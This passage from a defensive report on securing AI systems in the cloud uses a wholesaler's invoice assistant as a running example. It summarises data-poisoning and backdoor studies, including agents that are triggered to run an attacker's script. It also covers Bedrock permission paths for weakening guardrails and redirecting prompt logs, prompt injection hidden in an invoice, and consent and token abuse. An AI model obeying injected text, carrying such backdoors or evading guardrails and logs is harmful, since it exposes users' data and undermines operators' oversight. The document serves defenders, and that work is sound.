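The application can close most of the remaining gap by checking the user's permission in the original store just before it gives a document to the model. If each check takes 50 milliseconds, checking twenty candidates one after another would add a second to every question, while checking only the final two would add a tenth of a second. A sensible design therefore uses the labels to narrow the search and the live check to confirm the result. Neither the labels nor the live check removes text that the assistant has already disclosed, which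 may remain in Marta's old conversations, the logs and an agent's memory.

### From a bucket to an answer

Anyone who can write to `supplier-invoices` can add a document that the search service will copy into the index at its next update. They need no permission on the model or the index. The model then receives that document whenever it resembles a question closely enough.

Such a document can still rank highly in a very large collection. In *SilentRetrieval* (2026), planted passages reached the top ten results 86.4% of the time in a collection of 100,000 passages and 74.2% of the time in one of 21 million. The attack's success rate at changing the model's answers fell more, by 18.3 percentage points, perhaps because genuine passages in the same prompt counteracted the planted ones.

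Small collections are easier to influence than large ones. *FORGE* (2026) tested attacks on research agents, which run many searches and combine the results into a report. Two or three planted documents strongly steered the agents when they used a local store with no competing evidence. When the planted documents competed with results from a network search, five scored 26.4% on the same measure of influence. The share of retrieved documents that were planted mattered more than how many there were, so the wholesaler's small index is an easier target than the open web. These averages come from only 25 questions.

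An attacker may be able to mislead a model without writing anything false, by restoring an old file or stopping the index from updating so that the model relies on information that used to be true. In *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026), GPT-5.5 answered at least 92% of questions correctly in each subject without documents. Outdated documents misled it on 74 of 83 medical questions but only 12 of 46 legal questions.

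Writing to training data takes longer to have an effect, but the effect is harder to undo. Suppose an intruder adds invoices to the wholesaler's cleaned-text bucket that all have the same reference code and are labelled as a type of expense that needs no approval. The next model trained on that data learns to associate the code with that type of expense. It then has a backdoor, a behavior that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, here the reference code. Revoking the intruder's access or deleting the invoices doesn't change the trained weights, so the wholesaler would have to return to an earlier model or train a new one on clean data.

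### The 250-document experiment

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested researchers' long-held assumption that an attacker had to control some percentage of a model's training data, which would make the largest models the hardest to poison. In this joint study, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). In the main comparison, each model trained on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, so the largest trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

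Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, continued with a trigger phrase and ended in random tokens. A model that learned the backdoor would write normally until the trigger appeared, then produce gibberish. The team measured this with perplexity, which rises as text becomes harder to predict. An increase of 50 after the trigger meant the text had visibly broken down.

With 250 poisoned documents, models of every size passed that threshold easily, with increases above 200. With 100 documents, the attack failed. The 250 documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, so their share of the largest model's training data was tiny:

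```
250 × 1,680 tokens             = 420,000 poisoned tokens
420,000 ÷ 260,000,000,000      = 0.00016%
```

The team found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset, which is closer to what a wholesaler would do. The team taught Llama-3.1-8B to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a trigger. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely affected the attack's success, which depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples.

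The figure of 250 isn't a general threshold. Gibberish is an easy behavior to teach and does limited harm, and the models were small by current standards. The study didn't test whether the backdoor would survive post-training, the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a related experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor that switched the model from English to German.

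Anthropic argues that poisoning somewhat favors defenders, because the attacker must commit to the documents before the defender inspects the data and the finished model. It adds that attackers were already limited mainly by the difficulty of getting documents into a training set at all. Both points are reasonable for an attacker who posts text on the web and hopes a developer collects it, but an attacker who can write to the training bucket doesn't have that difficulty and can add documents after the defender inspects the data.

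The developer can prevent the late addition by recording a hash of every file it has inspected and having the training job reject any file whose hash isn't on the list, as long as the processing worker can't edit that list. Inspection is more practical for small datasets. If 250 of the wholesaler's 50,000 invoices were poisoned, a random sample of 500 would include at least one poisoned invoice about 92% of the time, though the person checking would still have to recognize it.

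### Backdoors that survive later training

Hu, Hu and colleagues answered the question about post-training in an October 2026 follow-up, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1% was poisoned, then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that run commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make an agent download and run a script from the attacker's server, so the attacker could later change the script without touching the model.

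One trigger was any file path containing the word "anthropic". Such a path could already exist on a target's computers, so the attacker wouldn't have to send the agent anything. The most effective poisoned documents looked like ordinary technical writing, such as notes on a software change, and stated that the path required the command.

The largest model issued the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of the test prompts, and the smallest did so on 13.1%. The attack would be less reliable on a single request, where the largest model's average rate could have been as low as about 8%. But a busy agent may encounter the same trigger many times, and the attacker needs only one success. With a rare string of symbols as the trigger, the largest model's rate was 10.5%.

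The main experiment used about 100 million poisoned tokens, roughly 240 times as many as in the 250 documents. The attack still had some success against the largest model when only 0.0005% of the training tokens, or about 500,000, were poisoned. All three models trained on the same amount of text, so the experiment doesn't establish whether the number or the percentage of poisoned documents matters for this more complex behavior. It also showed that clean post-training doesn't reliably remove a backdoor.

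Ordinary quality tests wouldn't have caught the backdoor either. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, against 58.3% for a clean one. Benchmarks can still reveal cruder tampering with the data in a training bucket. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) corrupted training text without adding a hidden trigger and found that the models performed worse on clean text as the corrupted share grew.

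### Eight permission paths into Bedrock

A model on a hosted platform also depends on settings, and changing those can be quicker than poisoning its data. In March 2026, XM Cyber, the company behind one of the Vertex AI studies, published eight ways to misuse permissions around Amazon's Bedrock. Its researcher Eli Shparaga describes them in a contributed article for The Hacker News (2026). Grouped by target, they are:

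| Target | Paths | Permissions or access needed | What an intruder can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data sources and indexes | 2 | `s3:GetObject` on the source bucket, or access to stored credentials | Read documents directly, or take over the index |
| Prompts | 1 | `bedrock:UpdatePrompt` | Change the instructions in a shared template |
| Guardrails | 1 | `bedrock:UpdateGuardrail` or `bedrock:DeleteGuardrail` | Weaken or remove the filters on prompts and answers |
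| Agents and workflows | 3 | `bedrock:UpdateAgent`, `lambda:UpdateFunctionCode` or `bedrock:UpdateFlow` | Rewrite an agent's instructions, replace a tool's code or reroute data |
| Logs | 1 | `bedrock:PutModelInvocationLoggingConfiguration` or `s3:DeleteObject` | Send future prompts to another bucket, or delete evidence |

Shparaga says that each path starts with a "low-level permission", a description that fits some paths better than others. Few administrators would consider permission to update an agent minor, since it lets the holder change what the agent does. The paths through other services are easier to overlook. Bedrock agents often run their tools on Lambda, Amazon's service for running short programs. An administrator who reviews only permissions beginning with `bedrock:` won't notice that a developer with `lambda:UpdateFunctionCode` can replace a tool's code.

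Even at companies that don't record prompts, an intruder with permission to redirect the logs can also turn logging on. The intruder could then collect new prompts, including the documents that retrieval adds to them, without permission to read the original buckets.

A changed prompt is hard to spot because the application's code stays the same, so there is no new deployment to review. Companies can reduce this risk by having applications call a fixed, numbered version of a prompt and by letting very few people change which version they call.

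The study identifies permissions worth restricting, but it doesn't measure how often companies grant them too widely, and Shparaga names no company that lost data this way. XM Cyber also had a commercial interest in the research. In a press release on 17 March, the company called it central to launching new features that map such attack paths (XM Cyber, 2026).

In *Novel Bedrock Attack Techniques*, Parizer and Peleg (2026) of Varonis, another security company, showed how someone could get around a production application's guardrail by using a more permissive one from another account in the same organization. They recommend using IAM to require a specific guardrail in production. AWS's *Implementing least privilege access for Amazon Bedrock* covers the condition for this, `bedrock:GuardrailIdentifier`. But an intruder who can edit the required guardrail could still weaken it, so the company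 running the application also has to restrict permission to edit it.

Parizer and Peleg also showed that an intruder could take the SharePoint password that a Bedrock knowledge base uses to fetch documents and use it to enter SharePoint directly. To prevent this, they recommend an explicit deny on the stored password.

### A bucket that belongs to someone else

An outsider may be able to alter a company's code even when every permission in the company's account is correct, if a program uses the wrong storage bucket. AWS's *CVE-2026-4269* (2026) disclosed such a flaw in the AgentCore starter toolkit, the program that also generated the wildcard roles. Versions before 0.1.13 didn't verify who owned a bucket used in building an agent, so an outsider could insert code that would run as part of the agent.

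The official record, MITRE's *Improper S3 ownership verification in Bedrock AgentCore Starter Toolkit* (2026), classifies the flaw under unverified ownership and predictable identifiers. Together these suggest how an attack would work. Bucket names have traditionally been unique across all of Amazon's customers, so whoever creates a name first gets it:

1. The attacker works out which bucket name the toolkit will use for a particular customer, and creates that bucket in the attacker's own account.
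2. The customer's toolkit finds a bucket with the expected name and uploads the agent's code to it.
3. The attacker changes the code before the build process fetches it.
4. The customer deploys the altered agent, which runs with the role the customer gave it.

The attacker needs no permission in the customer's account, because the attacker owns the bucket. A program can prevent this by stating which account it expects to own the bucket. Amazon's storage service then refuses the request if a different account owns it.

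AWS said the flaw affected customers who used an older version for builds after 24 September 2025, and told them to upgrade. *CVE-2026-4269* (2026), from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists a severity of 5.8 out of 10 under the newest scoring system and 7.5 under the previous one. Neither score accounts for the permissions in each agent's role. If a role had the toolkit's old wildcard permissions, altered code could also have read the other agents' memories.

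### Protecting stored weights

The serving program has to read the expense model's weights, and so does the training job when it resumes from a saved copy. A testing job may need to read them too. Developers can usually work through the model's API, so they don't need permission to download the weights. Backups need the same restrictions as the original, because a thief can run the model from either.

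Alerts alone are a weak defense for a small model. If the wholesaler's expense model has seven billion parameters of two bytes each, the file is 14 gigabytes, and a thief could copy it in less than two minutes over a connection of one gigabit per second. A one-terabyte model would take more than two hours. Limiting outgoing traffic to ten megabits per second would stretch that to about nine days, which gives the model's owner time to notice, but copying the expense model would still take only about three hours.

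Encryption protects the weights from someone who steals a disk, but a cloud storage service normally decrypts a file for any caller with permission to read it. If the company keeps the decryption key under a separate permission, an identity with an overly broad storage role can't read the weights unless it also has permission to use the key. The program that serves the model needs both permissions, so an intruder who takes over that program still gets the weights.

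A provenance signature lets the serving program detect whether an intruder has replaced a model's weights. After training, a trusted program hashes the weights and signs the hash with a private key, and the serving program checks the signature before loading the file. The signature doesn't hide the weights or show that they are safe. A model trained on poisoned data would still receive a valid signature, because nobody changed the file after training. An intruder could also restore an older signed model with a known weakness, unless the serving program checks the version. The signature doesn't protect the weights if the same role can both overwrite and sign them, as a single role for the whole pipeline might.

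A signed record can also list the hashes of the training files. A company that discovers a poisoned file can then find out which of its models were trained on it, though the record doesn't prevent poisoning.

Weights have to be decrypted before a model can run, and an administrator of the machine can ordinarily then read them from memory. Confidential computing uses special hardware to keep a program's memory encrypted and separate from the rest of the machine. In a process called attestation, the hardware also produces a signed measurement of the program it has loaded. A key service can check that measurement and release the decryption key only to an approved program, so the company doesn't have to trust everyone who runs the machine.

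| Threat | Encryption with a separately controlled key | Signature checked before loading | Confidential computing with attestation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thief can read the bucket but can't use the key | Weights stay unreadable | No effect | No effect on the stored file |
| Intruder replaces the weights | Little effect | Serving program rejects the file | Helps only if the approved program checks the file |
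| Machine's administrator reads its memory | No effect | No effect | Weights stay encrypted |
| Poisoned data enters training | No effect | Poisoned model gets a valid signature | No effect |
| Intruder takes over the serving program | Intruder can read the weights | No effect | Intruder may read them from inside the protected area |

Confidential computing slows workloads somewhat and is harder to set up, and researchers with physical access to machines have broken such protections before. It makes the most sense for a company that puts valuable weights on hardware it doesn't control. The wholesaler's expense model is probably worth more to the wholesaler than to a thief, so it would be better to spend its money on separate roles for training and serving, a signature check, and an earlier copy of the model that the training job can't overwrite.

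## How can an agent prove what it is and whom it acts for?

Separate cloud roles distinguish the wholesaler's training job from its serving program, but a role identifies only the program that uses it. A query from `invoice-assistant` to the payments database doesn't show whether Marta or Daniel, the finance director, asked the question, or which supplier it was about. Whether a service should answer depends on which program is calling, which person it is working for, and what task that person gave it. Many credentials that agents use today establish only one of these facts.

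### Borrowed logins and shared accounts

Suppose a sales manager builds an agent inside the customer records system to write follow-up emails. The quickest way to connect it is to click "Allow", which gives the agent an OAuth token with the manager's own access. The token identifies the manager to the records system but doesn't indicate that a program is using it. If the agent deletes 300 contacts overnight, the log records the deletions under the manager's name. The agent may also keep its access after the manager moves to another job.

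*AI agents inherit employee access, and nobody's watching how they use it* (Markovic, 2026) gives figures on such agents from Nudge Security, a company that monitors its customers' use of AI tools. Among organizations with at least one agent, the median had seven and about 44% had more than ten. Since at least half had seven or fewer, at most about 6% had eight to ten, so organizations seem to have either a handful of agents or a lot of them. More than half had agents on two or more platforms, each with its own permission settings to check.

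Nudge took these figures from anonymized records of its customers' systems, which are better evidence than a questionnaire because a security team can't report agents it doesn't know about. But companies that buy a monitoring product may not be typical. The counts also include agents with dedicated accounts, so they don't measure how many agents borrow an employee's login. Otsuka and colleagues cite a survey in which 21.9% of organizations treated agents as identities in their own right and 45.6% ran them on shared API keys.

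When agents share a service account, the log identifies neither the agent that acted nor the person it acted for. If ten agents use one account, the account must have every permission that any of them needs. An administrator who disables it to stop one agent stops all ten.

Agents that work inside an employee's browser are especially hard to distinguish from the employee. *We Built An Agent That Broke All of Our Security Rules* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes one that the security company Token built to open pages and fill in forms in its own product. The browser sends the same session cookie whether the user or the agent clicks. Token could make the agent identify itself and stop it from saving anything without the user's approval, because it wrote both the agent and the product. An outside agent working in somebody else's application doesn't identify itself this way.

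### Identifying the program with SPIFFE

SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) is an open standard for identifying which program is calling. It gives each running program a name, such as `spiffe://wholesaler.example/invoice-assistant`. Here `wholesaler.example` is the trust domain, a group of systems whose identities a single authority signs. The program proves its name with a signed document, preferably a certificate.

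A program that starts with no password still has to show that it deserves the certificate. SPIRE, the best-known software for SPIFFE, checks the program from outside. SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts* sets out a process that would work like this for the invoice assistant:

1. An administrator registers a rule that a program running under the Kubernetes service account `invoice-assistant` gets the name above.
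2. A helper program starts on each node and proves which node it is on. On AWS, it sends the SPIRE server an identity document that Amazon gives the machine, and the server checks the document with AWS.
3. The server signs certificates for the programs that may run on that node and sends them to the helper.
4. The assistant asks the helper for its identity, without giving a name or a password.
5. The helper asks the node's kernel which process is calling, and asks Kubernetes which service account that process runs under.
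6. If the answers match the rule, the helper gives the assistant its certificate and a private key.

The certificate lasts one hour by default, according to CNCF TAG Security's *SPIFFE/SPIRE Security Self-assessment*, and the software replaces it automatically. A thief who copies only the certificate can't impersonate the assistant, because each connection also requires the private key. SPIFFE also allows identity tokens but recommends certificates where possible, because someone who intercepts a token can reuse it.

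Unlike a metadata service, SPIRE checks the individual process, so two programs on one node can have different identities. This depends on isolating the programs from each other, and SPIFFE assumes that one program can't steal another's credentials. An intruder with root access to a node, as OpenAI's models had at Hugging Face, could presumably take the identity of every program running there.

### Adding the person with token exchange

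A certificate for the assistant contains no information about Marta. The wholesaler could give the assistant a token that makes it look exactly like her, which the OAuth standards call impersonation. With delegation, the assistant keeps its own identity and shows that it is acting for her. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693) defines a way to do either.

When Marta signs in, the company's authorization server issues a token for use with the assistant. The assistant sends this token back to the server with proof of its own identity, and asks for a new token that works at the payments service. The proof could be its SPIFFE document, if the server accepts those. The server checks both identities and whether the assistant may act for Marta. It then issues a token whose contents might be:

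```
{
  "iss":   "https://login.wholesaler.example",
  "sub":   "marta@wholesaler.example",
  "act":   { "sub": "spiffe://wholesaler.example/invoice-assistant" },
  "aud":   "https://payments.wholesaler.example",
  "scope": "payments:read:holm-timber",
  "exp":   1776161100
}
```

The issuer (`iss`) is the server that signed the token. Marta is the subject (`sub`), the person whose authority the assistant uses, and the assistant is the actor (`act`). The audience (`aud`) is the only service that should accept the token. The scope allows one kind of action for one supplier. The last number is the expiry time in seconds since the start of 1970. This token expires at 10:05 UTC on 14 April 2026, five minutes after the server issued it.

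If the assistant sends only Marta's token, with no proof of its own identity, the result can't be delegation, and the payments service would receive a token that looks like Marta's own. The server should also identify whoever requests an exchange. Otherwise, someone who stole one token could trade it for tokens to other services.

### What the assistant may do for Marta

The new token should allow only what Marta, the assistant and the task all permit:

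```
effective permission = what the user may do ∩ what the agent may do ∩ what the task needs
```

The symbol ∩ means the overlap between sets. For Marta's question about Holm Timber's March invoice, the rule gives these results:

| Action | Marta may | Assistant may | Task needs it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read Holm Timber's payments | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
| Read other suppliers' payments | Yes | Yes | No | Refused |
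| Change Holm Timber's address | Yes | No | No | Refused |
| Read the pay-review memo in the index | No | Yes | No | Refused |

If Marta had asked why costs rose in March, the task might have needed the memo, and the only reason to refuse access would have been that she herself lacked permission. An ordinary cloud role checks only the third column. An agent with a borrowed login gets access to everything in the second column.

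RFC 8693 provides fields for this information but doesn't require the authorization server to calculate the overlap. The company running the server has to write that policy, and each service defines its own scopes. If the finest scope at the payments service is `payments:read`, the token can't limit the agent to Holm Timber, so the application has to enforce that limit separately.

A token that covers several services tends to be too broad, because each of its scopes applies at every service. Suppose a task requires the assistant to read payments and write notes on invoices. One token for both services would need the read scope and the write scope, so it would also allow the assistant to read invoices and write payments. Two tokens, each with one scope and one audience, avoid this.

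### When one agent calls another

Suppose Marta asks, "Have we paid Holm Timber's March invoice, and did everything on it arrive?" The invoice assistant can look up the payment, but a separate delivery agent handles the warehouse records. That agent also corrects delivery quantities, which Marta isn't allowed to do.

The permission for each agent in the chain should start from what the agent before it had:

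```
P₀ = what Marta may do
Pₙ = Pₙ₋₁ ∩ what agent n may do ∩ what agent n's part of the task needs
```

| Step | What the person or agent may do | What this step needs | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marta | Read invoices, payments and deliveries; change supplier addresses | (no limit yet) | All of these |
| Invoice assistant | Read invoices, payments and deliveries | Holm Timber's records for March | Read Holm Timber's invoices, payments and deliveries for March |
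| Delivery agent | Read and correct deliveries | Holm Timber's deliveries for March | Read Holm Timber's deliveries for March |

An overlap can only remove permissions, so no later agent can regain the ability to correct a delivery or change an address. But the blast radius grows with every identity an intruder can use, so the delivery agent must not have access to a broader credential of its own. If it also has a role that can edit the warehouse database directly, an intruder can ignore the token and use the role.

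In the token for the warehouse database, Marta is still the subject. The delivery agent is the current actor, and a second `act` field inside the first identifies the invoice assistant as the earlier one. Of the two actors, the standard lets the database consider only the current one in its decision, and Jones and colleagues describe the earlier names as "informational only". The database therefore couldn't use this field to refuse requests that had passed through the chatbot on the wholesaler's public website. The authorization server has to apply such a rule when it issues each token.

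### Why an MCP server may not forward a token

The current MCP specification, from July 2026, relies on the same separation of audiences. An MCP client requesting a token must name the server it will use the token with, and that server must reject tokens issued for anyone else. If the server calls another API, it needs a separate token from that API's authorization server. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) forbids the server from passing on the token it received from the client.

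Suppose the payments server forwarded Marta's token to the bank. The bank would have to accept a token meant for a different service, and other services might do the same. An intruder who took over one server could then use the tokens it received at all the others. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* adds that forwarding can let clients get around a server's request limits and can make the bank's log show the wrong caller.

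The ban still leaves developers to decide how the server gets its second token. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, October 2025), an OpenID Foundation paper, said that servers often relied on custom code for this. Token exchange is a standard alternative, but it works only if the bank's authorization server trusts the wholesaler's.

The specification is less strict about permissions that build up over time. If a client has permission to read invoices but calls a tool that also needs access to payments, the server refuses the request and names the missing scope. Under the procedure in Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), the client then requests a token with its old scopes as well as the new one, so that it keeps the access it needs for other work. A client that runs all day could end up with every scope any of its tasks required. Starting each task with a fresh token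 would prevent this, though the user might have to approve more requests.

The July release also tightened checks on where tokens come from. A client may use several authorization servers, and an attacker who runs one of them could trick the client into sending it a code that belongs to another. If a reply includes the server's name, clients must now compare it with the name they recorded at the start. The Agentic AI Foundation, which maintains the protocol, explains that clients must also keep each server's credentials separate. None of these rules apply to a local server that a client starts on the same machine and talks to directly. Such a server takes its credentials from its environment, so it may well use a long-term API key.

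### Microsoft, AWS and Google

Microsoft had released Entra Agent ID to customers by 1 May 2026, according to Microsoft's *Agent Identities, Blueprints, and Users* (2026). Entra Agent ID gives each agent an identity made from a template, called a blueprint. The agent has no credential of its own, and the blueprint obtains tokens for it. An administrator can disable every agent made from one blueprint at once. Each agent can also have a sponsor, a person or group accountable for it.

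According to Microsoft's *Agent OAuth flows*, when an agent works for a signed-in user, Entra ID requires one token from the user, addressed to the agent's blueprint, and another from the blueprint, identifying the agent. Entra ID then issues a token that identifies both the user and the agent, and can also identify the blueprint. Microsoft recommends logging the blueprint but not using it to decide on access, because a rule that admits a blueprint admits every agent made from it.

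The blueprint is also the weak point of this design, because permissions granted to it can pass to all its agents, and someone who steals its credential could presumably get tokens for any of them. A company that used one blueprint for both its public chatbot and its personnel agent would have much the same problem as if the two shared a service account.

AWS's AgentCore Identity gives each agent its own identity in a central directory. Since 30 April 2026, it has also supported token exchange, which lets an agent trade a user's token for a narrower one that names both the user and the agent and works at only one service (AWS, *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Identity now supports On-Behalf-Of (OBO) token exchange*, 2026).

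An application on AWS may still handle the user's identity in several ways. In one example from AWS, the agent searches company documents under its own role and relies on a filter to remove what the user isn't allowed to see. It reads a database with temporary credentials limited to that user, and uses token exchange only for data outside AWS. A mistake in the filter would therefore expose documents even if every exchanged token were correct. The tokens also depend on how the application identifies the user. If the agent's role still includes the action that accepts any user name, a compromised agent could claim to be working for Daniel.

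Google's agent identity, the alternative to its shared default account, is strongest at proving which program is calling, because each agent's token works only in that agent's own environment. Of the three companies, Microsoft offers the most convenient way to control many similar agents, but customers who use it give up some separation between agents.

### Unfinished standards

Token exchange is a published standard, but the rules for long chains of agents are still drafts. Anyone can submit a draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet, so a draft may never become a standard. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a consistent way for tokens to represent the user and the agents acting for them. The first version was set to expire on 1 November 2026. Auth0, which sells sign-in services, has already adopted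 the draft and uses its labels to mark whether each party in a token is a person or an agent.

RFC 8693 treats the earlier actors in a request as information only. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026), a draft from June, notes that the standard has no common rules for preserving or checking the path a request took. The draft offers six ways to record that path, some of which disclose only part of it. The choice would matter to a supplier that doesn't want customers to see the names of its internal agents.

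An IETF working group is also developing Web Bot Auth, which lets an agent sign its web requests so that a site can check which agent sent them. The draft doesn't cover delegation, so the signature doesn't identify the person the agent is working for.

NIST, the American standards agency, was at an earlier stage in April 2026. Its cybersecurity center had started a project on identity and authorization for AI agents. Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026), in *Who Governs the Machine?*, took this as a sign that official American standards were on the way. According to Otsuka and colleagues, the center had published a concept paper with five areas of focus but no implementation guidance. NIST had also launched a wider initiative on agent standards in February. A company that needs agent chains today has to build on drafts or on one vendor's product, and may have to redo the work later.

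### Agents from other companies

South's paper concludes that existing OAuth methods work well when one organization controls the agents and the services, and the user is present. They may fall short when agents cross company boundaries. Suppose Holm Timber's agent asks the wholesaler's server when Holm Timber will be paid. If the two companies exchange public keys, the wholesaler can verify a certificate from Holm Timber's trust domain. But the certificate proves only that Holm Timber's systems gave the agent its name, not that anyone at Holm Timber asked for the information or that both companies mean the same thing by `payments:read`.

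Microsoft's agent identities work only in the tenant where a customer creates them. A supplier can publish a blueprint that creates a separate identity in each customer's tenant, which helps each customer control its own copy. The wholesaler's simplest option is probably to register Holm Timber's agent as an outside client that can read Holm Timber's payments and nothing else. This takes manual work for each supplier, but the wholesaler doesn't have to trust the permissions Holm Timber gives its own agents.

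### Agents that create agents

An agent may split a long task among several new agents that exist for a few seconds each. SPIRE examines processes and issues identities to them according to rules an administrator registered in advance, so ten agents in one process all get the same certificate. Giving each agent its own process would separate them, but it takes more computing time, and the new processes still need a rule that covers them.

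The wholesaler can limit what temporary agents do without naming each one. The parent agent can request a narrower token for each part of the task, and the authorization server can refuse requests beyond a certain number of steps. A limit of three, for instance, would allow the invoice assistant, the delivery agent and one helper. A company whose agents legitimately use longer chains would have to raise the limit or redesign the work.

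### Consent that nobody reads

OAuth was designed for people who occasionally connect an application and read the consent screen first. South warns that people with many agents will face thousands of permission requests and approve them by reflex. Microsoft and AWS reduce the number of prompts. In Entra ID, an administrator can approve permissions once on a blueprint, and the blueprint's agents inherit them without asking each user. That makes sense if the administrator reads the permissions carefully, but employees may never learn that an agent can read their mail.

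An attacker can also bypass the consent screen. Some MCP servers connect many clients to an outside service under one fixed client name. After Marta approves that name once, the service may store a cookie in her browser and skip the consent screen next time. An attacker can then register a new client with the MCP server and send her a link. When she clicks it, the service finds the cookie and doesn't ask for consent, and the MCP server sends the attacker a code that opens her account. To prevent this, the specification requires the MCP server to get her approval for each new client before contacting the service. The July release also discourages the kind of automatic registration that the attack uses.

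Consent is even harder for an agent in a group chat. If Marta and Daniel both take part, the agent could use Daniel's permissions to put the pay-review memo in an answer that Marta can read. The agent should use only what everyone in the chat may see, but South found no widely used protocol for agents that serve several people at once.

### Revoking access halfway through a task

Exchanging a token creates a new one without linking it to the old one. If an administrator cancels Marta's original token at 10:01, the assistant's token for the payments service still works until 10:05 unless the company has built a way to pass the cancellation on.

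A chain of agents can make the delay longer. Suppose the authorization server gives each new token a full five minutes and checks only the token it receives, not Marta's account. If each agent exchanges its token just before it expires, three tokens in a row could extend her access to almost fifteen minutes. The sample agent token in Microsoft's documentation lasts about eight hours, so three in a row would last about a day. The server can prevent this by checking Marta's account at every exchange and never letting a new token outlast the one it replaces.

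A short-lived token can expire before a long task finishes. If an agent runs a stock check overnight with a five-minute token, the user may not be there to approve a new one. A refresh token would let the agent continue, but it would also give lasting access to anyone who stole it. Kurtz and Krawiecka favor "zero standing privilege", in which an agent gets access when a task starts and loses it automatically when the task ends. The agent running the stock check could renew its token every few minutes, but only while the task remained open, so it would lose access soon after the task closed.

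Cutting off an agent at the wrong moment can also do damage. If it has sent a payment but not yet recorded it, the next agent might pay again. The payments service can avoid this by checking for cancellation before it starts a payment, then completing the payment and the record together.

### A correctly identified agent can still be misled

Suppose Holm Timber's invoice contains a prompt injection, hidden text instructing the assistant to collect every supplier's payments. The assistant still has a valid certificate and a token that correctly names Marta and the assistant, but neither stops it from following those instructions.

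The token's scope does help, because `payments:read:holm-timber` doesn't give access to any other supplier's records. But if the model can request a broader token after reading the invoice, the hidden text can make it request `payments:read`, and the authorization server may issue it because both Marta and the assistant are allowed to read all payments. As under the least-agency rule, the application should therefore fix the scope before the model reads any documents and require Marta's approval for anything broader.

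Even the narrowest useful token leaves the attacker some influence. The hidden text could make the assistant tell Marta that Holm Timber's invoice is still unpaid, and she might pay it again. The assistant needs no extra permission to say this, so the wholesaler has to prevent the second payment elsewhere, for example by having the payments system reject an invoice number it has already paid.

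## Can defenders see what an AI system did in the cloud?

Cloud audit logs record which identity did what to which resource, and when, but they leave out text that affects an AI system's actions. If a supplier asks the wholesaler how a stranger got a list of its payments, someone has to find out which program read them, who was using it, and why it ran the query. The logs help mainly with identifying the program.

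### Two logs for one model call

When the invoice assistant calls a model on Bedrock, AWS's audit log, CloudTrail, records the call but not the prompt. The separate log of prompts and answers is off by default, according to AWS's *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3*. Bhatnagar's AWS guide, *Configure model invocation logging in Amazon Bedrock by using AWS CloudFormation*, calls collecting these logs a best practice.

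| Information | CloudTrail | Bedrock's prompt log |
|---|---|---|
| Caller's role and session name | Yes | Yes |
| Time and model | Yes | Yes |
| Caller's network address | Yes | No |
| Prompt, including retrieved text and tool results | No | Yes |
| Model's output, including the tool it named | No | Yes |
| What the application did next | Only the AWS calls that CloudTrail covers | No |

Neither log records why the model made a tool call. The model's output may include an explanation, but that explanation may not describe what led to the call.

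A customer who turns on the prompt log can still miss calls. The setting covers one account in one region, so a thief who uses stolen credentials in a region the company has never used may leave no record of their prompts. The log also covers only calls through the address `bedrock-runtime`. If developers switch to another Bedrock address, `bedrock-mantle`, their prompts stop appearing in the log, and a thief could presumably switch deliberately. By default, CloudTrail also leaves out reads of individual files and searches of the invoice index, which AWS classes as "data events" and charges extra to record.

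Intruders check these settings, as the first LLMjacking script did. *Securing AI Workloads in AWS* (Nuth, 2026) describes an intruder who found AWS credentials in a public bucket in November 2025 and had administrator access in under ten minutes. Before calling any models, the intruder confirmed that prompt logging was off. Nuth, who works for Tenable, recommends treating that check as a sign of attack. This is good advice for an account where nobody else makes the check, but Prowler, a tool that audits cloud settings, makes it too, so a legitimate audit can look like an attack.

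A change to the setting is more suspicious. detection.fyi's *AWS Bedrock Model Invocation Logging Disabled or Modified* reproduces a rule that searches CloudTrail for such changes. Administrators sometimes make them for good reasons, such as to move the logs, so someone has to check who made the change and whether the company owns the new destination.

### Tracing one query back to a document

The supplier's complaint leads an investigator to a database query that returned every supplier's payments at 10:02 on 14 April. The cause was a hidden line in Holm Timber's invoice, but the investigator doesn't know that yet and needs six records to establish it:

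| Question | Record | Identifier that links it to the others |
|---|---|---|
| What did the query read? | Database query log | Session ID, which the application adds to the query as a comment |
| Which tool call sent it? | Application's tool log | Session ID and the model's request ID |
| Who was using the assistant? | Application's sign-in log | Session ID |
| What had the model received? | Bedrock's prompt log | Request ID |
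| Which file did the text come from? | Application's search log | Session ID, file name and file version |
| Who put the file there? | CloudTrail, with file-level logging on | File name and version |

If the application doesn't add the session ID to its queries, the investigator can't use the database log to link a query to a session. The log shows only the assistant's database user, which is the same for everyone in the accounts department. The investigator can try to match the records by time. If staff ask 200 questions in an eight-hour day and each takes 20 seconds to answer, there is about a 13% chance that another question was in progress when the query ran. A public chatbot that answers 20,000 questions over 24 hours at the same speed would have four or five in progress at any moment, so times alone would rarely identify the right one.

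A missing file version can be worse, because it can mislead the investigator. The attacker still controls Holm Timber's mailbox and can send a "corrected" invoice under the same file name. If that invoice replaces the original, the investigator opens a harmless PDF. The bucket therefore has to keep old versions, and the search log has to record which version the model received.

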